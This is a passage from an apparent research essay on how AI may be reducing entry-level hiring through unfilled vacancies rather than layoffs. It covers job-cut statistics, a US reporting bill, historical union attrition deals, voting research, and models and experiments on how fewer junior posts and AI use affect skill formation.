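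Massenkoff and McCrory still made unemployment their main indicator, because an unemployed person wants a job and doesn't have one. A fall in advertisements for one occupation may do no harm if a related occupation has more openings. Unemployment is a reasonable indicator for deciding when people need emergency help. But it is a poor guide to whether employers still offer a way into skilled work, because a trainee accountant and a graduate stacking shelves both count as employed.

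Comparing unemployment between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI would miss a rise that affected every occupation equally. If graduates who could not find work in exposed occupations competed for jobs in shops and restaurants, some of the extra unemployment would appear among people whose occupations have little to do with AI. The gap between the two groups would then understate the effect.

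### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted figures on AI and job losses come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, up from 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of the year, 160% more than in the same period of 2025, and 214,218 since 2023.

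These numbers are small for the American labour market, where employers ordinarily lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. The cuts attributed to AI in 2026 equal less than 1% of the usual eleven-month total.

AI's share of announced job cuts has grown to 21%, partly because employers are announcing fewer cuts of other kinds. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 cuts from January to November, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. More than half of that drop came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. If the overall total had not fallen, AI's share would be about 12%.

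A single company can also dominate a month's figures. In November, Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods maker based in Ohio, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI among the reasons. Announced job cuts were about 14,500 higher than in November 2025 in consumer products and about 14,400 higher in Ohio, so this plan probably accounts for most of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI that month.

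Procter & Gamble might need few dismissals to carry out its plan. If 7% of a workforce left each year and the employer replaced nobody, a quarter of the jobs would be gone after four years. Announced job cuts can include posts that an employer intends to leave empty, but only when the employer publishes a target. They leave out a company that simply hires fewer graduates, because it has nothing to announce.

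Challenger counts the reasons employers state for job cuts, without checking them. An employer may cite AI when the real problem is weak sales, because automation sounds better to investors. SIEPR made a similar point about firms that were really cutting staff to pay for AI investment. Other employers may avoid mentioning AI to protect their reputation. The count also includes some announced cuts that never happen.

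Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, told the trade publication Human Resources Director that the firm's data did not show AI replacing workers en masse (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). Her comment is a good answer to claims of mass layoffs, but most of the missing jobs in the payroll study were never filled, so no worker was replaced.

The missing entry-level jobs could number several times the 214,218 cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023 if the payroll figures held nationally, or fewer than those cuts if the American Community Survey is more accurate. The payroll study also does not establish how many of these jobs are missing because of AI.

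Challenger also counts announced hiring plans. Employers have announced plans to hire 678,188 people in 2026, up 36% on the year before. But about 487,400 of these jobs, or 72%, are seasonal, such as sorting parcels before Christmas, and few of those are likely to offer training for a career.

### Payroll dashboards and employer surveys

Payroll records are currently the quickest way to see a fall in entry-level employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues update a public dashboard every month, with downloadable results by occupation. Official records with similar coverage of employers take much longer to become available. In their November 2026 paper, for instance, Meng and Chen could follow the Census Bureau's employment records only to the end of 2025.

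The dashboard depends on data from one private company, ADP. Outside researchers cannot examine the records, and ADP may review the study before publication to prevent the release of confidential information. Because the data cover few very small firms and none founded since 2021, the dashboard will show jobs disappearing even if young people have only moved to start-ups and small businesses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal would be frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. Much of this data already exists. American employers send their state a quarterly wage record for nearly every employee, and the Census Bureau builds its hiring statistics from these. If the records also included each worker's occupation, officials could track junior accountants or programmers separately, as researchers in Denmark can. Employers would have to do more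 paperwork, and the results would still arrive months late.

Even perfect employment records would not show why a post disappeared, so someone has to ask employers. The New York Fed asked firms in a survey whether they had hired fewer people because of AI, but managers can answer that only by guessing how many they would have hired without it.

Managers could more reliably answer a narrower question about how many of the last ten people who left they replaced, and at what level. A survey could then ask whether colleagues, software or a contractor took over the work of those who were not replaced, or whether the firm stopped doing it. If the same firms answered every year, researchers could see whether those that began using AI stopped replacing juniors afterwards, without asking managers whether AI was the cause.

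Tracking departures misses jobs that firms never created. A survey could instead ask firms how many people they would add if demand rose by 10%. If a firm of 1,000 people once answered 80 and now answers 20, it expects to need far fewer new staff for the same growth. The answers would be guesses, but researchers could later compare them with how many people firms added when demand rose.

### A bill to make employers report

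In November 2025, U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which would require large employers to report AI's effects on their staff. Warner said the bill would show which jobs were disappearing, who was retraining and where new opportunities were emerging, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025).

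The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced, and the official record lists no later step. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people it had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. It would also have to report recently occupied posts it had decided not to fill because AI had replaced or automated their functions. The Department would publish a summary and the underlying data on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website.

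The bill would count some unfilled vacancies, which none of the usual indicators does directly, but it would leave out posts that never existed. A firm of 1,000 employees that left 60 posts empty because of AI would report 60, while one that grew by 6% without adding posts would report none. If the second firm also hired ten people to install its AI tools, it would report ten jobs gained.

Because of this omission, the bill would miss most of the reductions at the firms Anthropic interviewed, which more often grew without hiring. The Department would also have to publish a regular analysis of AI's net effect on jobs, which could look too favourable if it counted new AI jobs but not the ones that growing firms no longer create.

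The wording on timing would also exclude some abandoned posts, because it covers only those that someone held "at any point during the prior quarter". Suppose an analyst resigns in February, and the firm waits to see whether an AI tool can do the work before deciding in September not to hire a replacement. The post was empty throughout the prior quarter, so the firm would not have to report it. Many employers would sensibly test a tool before giving up a post, so the count could miss the most deliberate decisions.

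Listed companies and federal agencies would have to report from the start. The Department would have 180 days to decide which private companies to include, considering their size, revenue and industry. Start-ups that use AI to stay small might well remain exempt.

The bill would require employers to give their industry but not the age of the people affected or the level of the post, so the published figures could not show whether beginners were losing opportunities unless the Department requested those details under a clause that lets it require other relevant information. Employers would also decide for themselves whether a change was "substantially due" to AI, and Challenger's count has the same weakness. If colleagues who use AI take over a departed analyst's work, one firm might report the post and another might not. The bill sets no penalty for a firm that gets this wrong or reports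 nothing.

It does allow the Department to collect the information through an existing survey. The job openings survey would be a natural choice, because employers already use it to report how many people they hired and how many left each month. If employers also reported how many of the people who left will not be replaced, and how many of those people held entry-level posts, the survey would provide a regular count without anyone having to decide whether AI was responsible.

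## Whether job losses without layoffs gain political attention

When a company closes a factory, reporters can name the town, the closing date and the people losing their jobs. They cannot do this when employers leave vacancies unfilled, because the people who would have been hired seldom know it, the posts disappear over months or years, and the employers are scattered across many cities. Unions could object, but they represent people who already have jobs. If this argument is right, employers can eliminate far more jobs by attrition than by dismissal before the loss becomes a political issue.

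New York's transit system is a fairly close comparison. In *Working-Class New York*, a history of the city's workers and their unions, Freeman (2000) reports that the Transit Authority cut its workforce by 18% through attrition, from 42,068 in 1955 to 34,360 in 1960, with the tacit approval of the Transport Workers Union.

In 1961 the Authority prepared to test a single train without a crew on a short shuttle line. The union's president, Michael Quill, called this "a terrific threat" and said he would shut down the whole system. An arbitrator made the Authority postpone the test. In its next contract, the union won a promise of no layoffs for two years and a driver on board during the trial. The Authority eventually abandoned the crewless train because it saved too little money.

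The union accepted the loss of 7,708 jobs that had become vacant but nearly went on strike over a train that threatened existing drivers' jobs. However, Quill was also reacting to all the jobs that crewless trains might eliminate later, so the number of jobs at risk may have mattered as well as whether anyone still held them.

Factory closures in the same city attracted much more attention, though the attention did not save the jobs. In 1954 the American Safety Razor Company announced that it would move its Brooklyn plant, which had 1,400 workers, to Virginia. Six hundred of the workers occupied the building, and their union organised a national boycott. The company left anyway and took only 18 production workers with it. Six months after the plant closed, 74% of the members who answered a union survey were still unemployed.

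### Insiders and outsiders

The economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower developed insider–outsider theory partly to explain why unemployed people cannot simply get a job by offering to work for less. Insiders are incumbents, and outsiders are people without a secure job. As Lindbeck and Snower (2000), in *Insiders versus Outsiders*, explain, insiders have an advantage because replacing them is expensive. The employer has to pay for recruitment, training and sometimes severance, and the remaining insiders can make life difficult for a newcomer who undercuts their pay. In simplified form:

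*highest wage an insider can demand = wage an outsider would accept + yearly cost of replacing the insider*

If an outsider would do a job for $40,000 and replacing the insider costs the equivalent of $6,000 a year, the employer will keep an insider who asks for up to $46,000. The outsider stays unemployed despite being willing to work for less.

The theory is about wages and unemployment, but the same conflict of interest arises when a union bargains over automation. Suppose a union with 1,000 members votes on a plan that eliminates 300 posts as people retire and pays every member $2,000. All the members gain, but the 300 people the employer would otherwise have hired may lose much more, and they have no vote. If the plan instead dismissed 300 members, they would have a strong reason to reject it, and many others would worry about being next.

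Members may still care about newcomers, who could be their own children. A union that stops gaining members also loses income and bargaining power. The theory therefore predicts that unions will fight harder against dismissals than against attrition, but not that they will ignore attrition.

Unions explain little of what is happening in American offices, because few office workers belong to one and employers mostly choose attrition without having to negotiate. Payroll records also do not suggest that experienced staff in exposed occupations are using their position to raise their base pay. The theory better explains why these staff have little reason to protest when their employer stops hiring juniors.

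### West Coast dockworkers in 1960

In October 1960 the union representing dockworkers on the American West Coast agreed to let employers mechanise. ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960) sets out the terms. Employers could change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. In return they would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million.

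The fund would top up dockworkers' pay if new methods left them with too few hours, but not if a decline in trade did. It covered "all present fully registered longshoremen and Clerks, minus attrition", so nobody who joined later would be protected and the number of men covered could only fall.

Carlsson's critical history, *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, reports that the deal offered men over 62 a $7,920 bonus to retire early. Younger workers criticised the deal sharply, and over a third voted against it. Eric Hoffer, a writer and dockworker, objected that his generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited.

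By Carlsson's figures, the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, so the workers' $29 million came to roughly one dollar for every seven saved. Trade boomed during those years, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the fund still held $13 million when the contract ended. Employers had paid this money in exchange for future jobs, but the union voted to give $1,200 of it to each of the coast's 10,000 existing full-time dockworkers.

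The agreement did protect existing dockworkers. According to Margaronis (2023), *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path ...?*, which summarises a book by Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, no one had been laid off by the late 1970s. Between 1960 and 1970 the number of registered dockworkers fell by only 10%, from 16,002 to 14,381, while productivity rose to 2.39 times its earlier level. At the old productivity and the same hours per man, handling the 1970 cargo would have required about 34,000 dockworkers. By this measure, employers avoided creating about 20,000 jobs, although trade would probably have grown less if handling had stayed expensive.

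Resisting mechanisation may not have been better for newcomers. On the East and Gulf coasts, where the union resisted more, the number of dockworkers fell by 35% over the same decade. Fairley argues that West Coast ports gained business by mechanising early. Those ports also benefited from growing trade with Asia, so the agreement was not the only cause of their gains.

Labor peace on the West Coast docks lasted until workers who already had jobs there ran short of work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974), containers had sharply reduced the available work by 1971, and the union and the employers disagreed over who should have the right to pack and unpack them. About 15,000 dockworkers went on strike and closed the ports for 134 days. President Nixon obtained a court order that interrupted the strike, and Congress later passed a law requiring arbitration.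 The dispute drew the attention of the president and Congress, but they wanted to reopen the ports rather than preserve dockworkers' jobs.

The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to eligible men in the senior class and 18 hours to those in the junior class. In 1973 the two sides agreed that employers could reduce the registered workforce only through normal attrition, unless both agreed to an exception.

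### New York's newspaper printers in 1974

The printers at New York's newspapers gave up future jobs even more completely. Their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, had long been able to veto new machines. A dispute in 1962–63, partly over automated typesetting, stopped most of the city's papers for 114 days. But in 1974, when printers at the *Daily News* deliberately slowed their work, the paper published without them and then locked them out for 18 days.

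Freeman describes the eleven-year contract that the *News* and *The New York Times* then signed with the union, which guaranteed the existing printers a job for life. There were 1,785 of them, including 810 at the *Times*, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The papers also offered $2,500 to anyone willing to retire and gave each printer six months of paid leave. In exchange, they could automate without limit, ignore seniority when assigning work, and leave posts empty when people left.

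In July 1978, the *Times* published its last edition set on Linotype machines, which cast lines of type in hot metal. Freeman reports that composing rooms became "ghost towns" within a few years. *The Decline of the Printers Union* (2020), a hostile account by the Trotskyist group Bolshevik Tendency, reports that the number of union printers at the *Times* fell from 1,200 in 1960 to barely 300, though the date of the second figure is unclear. Printers at the *Washington Post* also won a lifetime guarantee in 1974. About 20% of those with regular posts accepted a buyout when they signed, and the paper offered more buyouts every two or three years, according to the American Postal Workers Union (APWU 2003).

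Freeman calls the security of this generation of printers and dockworkers a magnificent achievement for their unions. But the printers' union shrank until it could survive only by merging with a larger one. Automation also let managers publish during a strike, which Freeman links to the fierce attacks that the *News* and the *Post* made on their unions two decades later. Each printer's job was secure, but as a group the printers gradually lost the power to stop the presses. This history gives some support to the claim that people can lose influence before they organise to defend it.

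Attrition was only one reason New Yorkers accepted the loss of future jobs so calmly. Freeman thinks few working-class people minded the decline of manual work unless it threatened their own jobs, because they hoped their children would do something better. One garment worker, a strong union supporter, asked an interviewer whether anyone would want their children to work in the industry. Other work was also plentiful. The city gained 321,500 jobs between 1955 and 1969, and unemployment had fallen to 3.1% by the end of that period.

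Parents may worry more about the loss of entry-level jobs in law, software and consulting, since they hoped their children would get such jobs. Parents also vote, and they can see when a son or daughter is still looking for work a year after graduating. The young people who miss out are therefore less politically isolated than their own number of votes suggests.

Unions sometimes bargained for newcomers. In 1962 New York's construction electricians went on strike and won a 25-hour basic week. To help pay for it, they let contractors use more apprentices, who earned less. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People pressed the union to admit Black trainees, and over 200 of the 1,020 apprentices who joined that year were Black or Puerto Rican. The case shows that an organisation outside the workplace can speak for people who do not yet have a job there. However, these electricians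 had plenty of work, and a union might not do the same while its occupation shrank.

### How people vote when their occupation shrinks

Modern research on voting has focused on routine jobs, such as factory and clerical work, which shrank over several decades without a matching rise in dismissals. Kurer and Gallego (2019), in *Distributional consequences of technological change*, followed 66,267 people in British household surveys from 1991 to 2015. They compared each person's first reported occupation with their situation at the last interview, on average about five years later.

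| Situation at the last interview | Began in routine work (%) | Began in low-skilled manual work that is not routine (%) | Began in high-skilled work that is not routine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of work | 64 | 73 | 80 |
| Another type of work | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Unemployed | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Retired | 8.5 | 6.2 | 8.3 |

Routine workers were no more likely to become unemployed than low-skilled workers in non-routine manual jobs. Of those who changed their type of work, slightly more moved up than down. The average age of routine workers also rose, so Kurer and Gallego concluded that routine work declined mainly because fewer young people entered it. However, Maczulskij (2024), in *Occupational Mobility of Routine Workers*, found that routine occupations shrank largely because people changed jobs.

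Kurer and Gallego considered what this pattern might mean for politics, though they did not measure votes. They would not expect people who retire or move to a better job to become very angry. Those who stayed in routine work had a more mixed experience. When an industry's stock of computers and software rose by £1 per hour worked, high-skilled workers outside routine jobs earned almost £60 more a month, while routine workers gained only about half as much and became no more satisfied with their jobs. Kurer and Gallego add that their analysis leaves out future entrants to the labour market, who might cause a backlash of their own.

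Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, used surveys that followed individuals in Germany, Switzerland and Britain to compare how routine workers voted if they stayed in their occupation with how they voted if they moved to other work or lost their jobs. People who change jobs may have had different opinions and careers beforehand, so he weighted the respondents to make the groups' earlier histories more alike.

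He found that a sense of falling behind, not unemployment or poverty, drove support for right-wing populist parties. People who remained in a shrinking occupation worried about their place in society and became more receptive to socially conservative and nostalgic appeals, while those who lost their jobs responded with economic demands. Technology can therefore change politics even when few people are laid off. But if voters blame immigration or the political establishment, their reaction may do nothing to bring back the jobs that disappeared.

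Kurer's result may not carry over to AI. The number of experienced workers is growing in the American occupations most exposed to AI, so these workers have less reason to feel that their occupation is in decline. The people missing out are those who never entered these occupations, and they may not vote. Haeusermann (2019) argues in *Dualization and electoral realignment* that unemployment and insecure work in Europe are most common among service workers, who mostly abstain from voting. In her account, the rise of right-wing populism depends on skilled and routine manufacturing workers, who are traditional labor-market insiders.

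People can still resent a career they never had. Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, used German household surveys to predict the occupational status that each person might have expected, given their father's education and job, their own school grades and other facts about their childhood. They then calculated:

*status gap = status achieved − status expected*

People who fell short of the status they expected were more likely to abstain, less likely to support mainstream parties and more likely to vote for radical ones. Kurer and van Staalduinen expected those from poorer backgrounds to turn to the radical right and those from more privileged backgrounds to turn to the radical left. A lawyer's daughter who cannot get a first job at a law firm could be in the second group without ever having been dismissed. The result is an association and may not be causal.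 Because it concerns the status people eventually reach, a similar reaction to AI might take years to appear.

Studies of robots also find electoral effects. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, compared American local labour markets and found that those more exposed to industrial robots swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not risen in the years before the election. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* (2025) cites considerable evidence that workers exposed to technological change become more supportive of the populist and radical right. But the mix of dismissals, weaker pay and unfilled vacancies that robots caused varied from place to place, so exposure to robots does not show which of these voters reacted to.

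In research on trade, voters' reactions to job losses depended on more than the number of jobs lost. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) compared local job losses in the United States with changes in the president's share of the vote. Voters reacted considerably more to jobs lost to foreign competition, especially when companies moved work abroad, than to jobs lost for other reasons. Between 2000 and 2004, the reaction was weaker where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. The study compared causes of job loss, but it did not compare dismissals with vacancies that employers left unfilled.

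### What Americans think about AI in 2026

Opinion polls are the main evidence against the idea that AI's effects are going unnoticed. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* reported that result in all five surveys it compared. A Quinnipiac poll from September found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

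A year earlier, in the Harvard Youth Poll of late 2025, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 already saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. They could hold this view without knowing which employers had decided not to open a post. The argument that unfilled vacancies have no identifiable victims may therefore not hold for a generation, even if it holds for individuals.

However, these polls measure worry about AI in general, not pressure for a particular policy. A person who thinks AI is developing too fast might be worried about jobs, fraud, electricity prices or human extinction. Someone worried about jobs might want a tax on AI, subsidised traineeships, shorter working hours or no new law at all. Politicians can respond to general worry with a speech or an inquiry, but voters who demand a specific law can judge them by whether it passes.

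Majorities of both parties share the worry, so it may also do little to help voters choose between candidates. To show that it affected the November 2026 midterm elections, researchers would need evidence that some people voted differently because of what a candidate proposed to do about AI. They would also need evidence that concern about graduate jobs in particular changed votes, since a voter could strongly oppose AI without thinking about graduates.

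Public concern can also focus on the effects of AI that are easiest to see. Opponents of a data centre can name its site, speak at a planning meeting and try to stop construction, but there is no equivalent meeting about a trainee post that a company never opened. Such posts have received some attention in Congress, where Hawley and Warner's bill would make large employers report some of them but would not require anyone to hire.

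### How to tell whether the form of job loss matters

A direct test would compare places that lost similar numbers of jobs in different ways. Researchers could estimate:

*political response = a + b × jobs lost through dismissal + c × jobs lost through unfilled vacancies*

The response could be a change in votes, the amount of local press coverage or the number of bills legislators propose. Its level when no jobs disappear is *a*. If *b* and *c* were equal, only the number of jobs lost would matter. If *b* were much larger than *c*, people would be reacting more to dismissals than to the same number of posts left unfilled.

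Dismissals are more common in recessions, when voters are unhappy for many other reasons, so the places compared would also need similar economic conditions. In New York, factory departures almost vanished as a political issue after 1955, although well-known companies kept leaving. Freeman attributes this partly to the city's quick recovery from recession. If attrition drew little political response in a growing economy, the reason could simply be that people were finding other jobs.

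Dismissals also tend to harm each affected person more. In the figures cited earlier, long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost several times as much income as graduates who started work in a recession. A larger *b* could therefore reflect greater harm rather than greater visibility.

A survey experiment could separate the effect of how jobs are lost from the effect of how much harm results. Researchers would describe a firm of 1,000 people that ends the year with 60 fewer jobs than it would once have had. They would randomly assign respondents to read that the firm had dismissed 60 people, left 60 posts empty, or grown without adding posts. All respondents would read that 60 people had each lost the same amount of income as a result. They would then say whether they supported a specific measure, such as making the firm pay for traineeships. If support were higher among those who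 read about dismissals, the form of the loss would matter even when the number of people and the harm were the same.

Another group could read about jobs left unfilled without an estimate of how many people had lost income. If adding the estimate greatly increased support, poor information would partly explain the weak response, and better statistics could change it. If the estimate made little difference, people would probably regard a missed opportunity as less serious than a dismissal, however many people missed out.

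People can express concern in a survey without acting on it, so researchers would also need to study political responses in a country where the losses are already public. South Korea is a good candidate because its central bank has twice published figures on youth jobs lost in industries exposed to AI, and much of that loss came through weaker hiring. If Korean voters and parties pushed through measures to restore entry-level hiring before any mass layoffs, the claim that such losses escape political attention would be hard to defend.

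## Whether fewer junior posts weaken human decision-making

Leaving junior posts empty could weaken human decision-making in two ways. Employers who hire fewer juniors now may have fewer experienced people in ten or twenty years who can make difficult decisions or check an AI's work. Some junior posts also involve judgement, such as deciding benefit claims or reviewing contracts. If such a post is left unfilled and AI takes over the work, people immediately stop making those decisions.

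Economists have modelled the shortage of experienced people, and other researchers have tested how well people learn while using AI. There is much less evidence about decisions that pass to AI because a post was left unfilled.

### How a cut in junior hiring reaches the senior ranks

Suppose a profession takes in 100 people a year. Half of them become senior after ten years, and each senior works for another twenty. Every year 50 people become senior and 50 retire, so there are always 1,000 seniors (50 × 20).

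Employers then cut the intake by a fifth, to 80. For ten years the number of seniors does not change, because everyone due for promotion joined before the cut. After that, 40 people a year become senior while 50 retire, so the number falls by 10 a year until it settles at 800.

| What changes | Seniors after 10 years | After 20 | After 30 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake stays at 80 | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 800 |
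| Intake returns to 100 after 5 years | 1,000 | 950 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Intake returns to 100 after 10 years | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Intake stays at 100, but only 40% of new entrants become senior | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 800 |

The delay makes the problem hard to correct. If employers notice it only when the number of senior staff starts to fall, and restore junior hiring at once, the number still falls for another ten years. It does not fully recover until forty years after the original cut.

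The example assumes that employers always promote the same share of juniors, that nobody joins from another profession or country, and that seniors always retire after twenty years. In practice, a profession short of seniors would adjust. It could keep all 1,000 by promoting 50 of the 80 juniors instead of 40, or by persuading seniors to work for 25 years. Promoting more juniors does little harm if many good ones used to miss out for lack of vacancies, but it lowers standards if those who missed out were not good enough.

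The example also assumes a permanent cut. If the 11% fall in young people's employment in exposed American occupations reflected an equal and lasting cut in junior hiring, the example would end with 890 seniors. But the fall began only about four years ago, so it is weak evidence of how many juniors employers will hire over the next thirty years.

### Who pays for training

Many employers have trained juniors because the juniors' work paid for the training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The firm loses that income if AI reviews the contracts.

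*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain. In the model, trainees have no money to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so they pay by accepting wages below the value of their work. AI does much of the simple work for almost nothing, so "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing", as Rayo said in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). But AI also makes advanced trainees more productive, so the firm has more to gain from them towards the end of their training.

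Which effect wins depends on a single ratio:

*expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI*

If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If the ratio is lower, training becomes shorter and may be less profitable than before, and further advances in AI could end training altogether.

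Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $300,000 of work a year with AI's help, and a novice has to produce $75,000 to do better than AI alone. The ratio of these figures is 4, so training is safe. AI then improves, and the figures rise to $360,000 and $150,000. The trained lawyer is more productive than before, but the ratio has dropped to 2.4, so the firm has less to teach that AI can't already do.

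A simplified version of the calculation shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid and leaves as soon as their knowledge would earn them more elsewhere. To keep the trainee, the firm has to pass on its knowledge gradually. The longer the training lasts, the less the trainee can know at the start. If training lasts *T* years and the discount rate is *r*, the trainee's work is worth this much to the firm:

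*value of the trainee's work = yearly output when fully trained × T × e^(−rT)*

The value is highest when *T* is 1/*r*. At a discount rate of 10%, that means ten years of training, and the trainee starts at 1/*e*, or 37%, of full output. If AI can already do everything a person at that level can, the trainee must start at a higher level and the training must be shorter. The firm then earns less from the training, unless AI has raised the output of trained people enough to compensate.

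Training could also suffer while employers open as many junior posts as before. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, the economist Enrique Ide models an economy in which people are first novices and then experts. Each novice works for one expert and eventually becomes exactly as skilled. The best experts each train several novices, so the next generation is better than the last:

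*growth of output per generation = (novices per expert)^θ*

Here θ is larger when exceptional experts are more common. In Ide's illustration, each expert needs 1.7 novices and θ is 0.5, so output grows by 30% per generation. If machines then take over part of the novices' work and each expert needs only 1.2 novices, growth falls to 10%.

Automation initially raises output by 68%, because machines do the work better and the best experts no longer need their novices, who go to work for weaker experts instead. But these novices also learn from the weaker experts, so they later have less skill to pass on. After three generations the gain has disappeared, and after four, output is 16% lower than it would have been without automation. No novice has lost a job, so figures on junior employment would not reveal the decline.

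In this model, the best experts take on too few novices because novices cannot pay them what the training is worth. Banks will not lend against knowledge because they cannot repossess it, and wages cannot go below zero. The experts therefore ignore some of the future benefit of training when they decide whether to automate.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism, not a forecast. Nobody has yet tracked whether AI is moving juniors away from the best mentors, but there is some evidence that mentors matter. Ide cites research at a large American company in which young engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. He also cites a study of economists who finished their doctorates when universities were hiring few people. These economists started at lower-ranked institutions and produced less research for years afterwards.

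### Software engineers in South Korea

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, a study of software engineering, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six engineers with at least six years' experience and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers. In the interviews, held in March 2026, the engineers said they used AI for routine coding, debugging and documentation that they would once have given to juniors.

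One of them, the founder of a start-up, had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He could think of nothing a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won. Yet he had learned the trade through similar junior work, writing and debugging code as a part-time developer at university. He said that experienced engineers could judge AI's output because of what they had been through, that the next generation would not be able to, and that nobody had a solution.

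His decision was reasonable for the start-up, which would bear little of the harm from a shortage of engineers ten years later. Garicano and Rayo describe this problem, though here the employer dismissed people instead of leaving posts empty.

At a large company, by contrast, another senior engineer said that juniors' work and what they learned had hardly changed, except that they now had AI. Yu and Moon suggest that large firms with formal training may protect junior work better than start-ups do, but two people are too few to establish this.

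The younger group worried that they were learning less even before they started work. One had taken two similar university courses and got the same grade in both. He felt he had learned much more in the course where he did the work himself, while in the other he had mainly got better at using ChatGPT. He had first tried to do his assignments without AI, but gave up when classmates who used it were getting nearly perfect marks.

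Yu and Moon found their interviewees through personal contacts and do not claim that these experiences are typical. The younger interviewees had not yet held a junior post, so they could not say what juniors learn at work.

### What people learn while using AI

If juniors who use AI learn less, a profession could run short of experienced people without any cut in hiring. In the earlier example, if the share of juniors who become senior fell from 50% to 40%, the effect would be the same as cutting the intake by a fifth. If both happened, there would eventually be 640 seniors (80 × 0.4 × 20).

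In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when they check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better on these questions because they had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

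How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The four who had AI write everything finished fastest and averaged 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own mistakes averaged 65%, almost the same as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the seven may have been better or more motivated programmers.

The quiz also came straight after a single short session. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) followed people for slightly longer. In that study, 55 students wrote programs with or without AI and then tried to recall a line of their own code. Two days later, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The students without AI had spent almost twice as long on one of the tasks, so some of the difference may come from time spent rather than from AI itself.

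People may not notice that they are learning less, because their results with AI look good. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles, with AI available only in the middle phase. In the final phase, people who had asked the AI for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, but either way, performance with AI overstated what people could do alone. An employer who promotes juniors based on their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate their skill.

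Other experiments found that AI can help people learn, or at least need not harm their learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a mathematics trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam results. In another trial, with 211 people, access to AI raised scores on a later test without it, mainly among those who had asked it to explain things.

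Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is reducing skills across a whole population. The experiments that measure learning are small and short, and the companies with data on millions of users do not test what those users can do without AI. The example with 1,000 seniors depends on what happens to juniors over years of work, and none of the experiments followed them for that long.

### Whether experienced people lose skills

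Experienced people could also become worse at checking AI if they rely on it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months afterwards.

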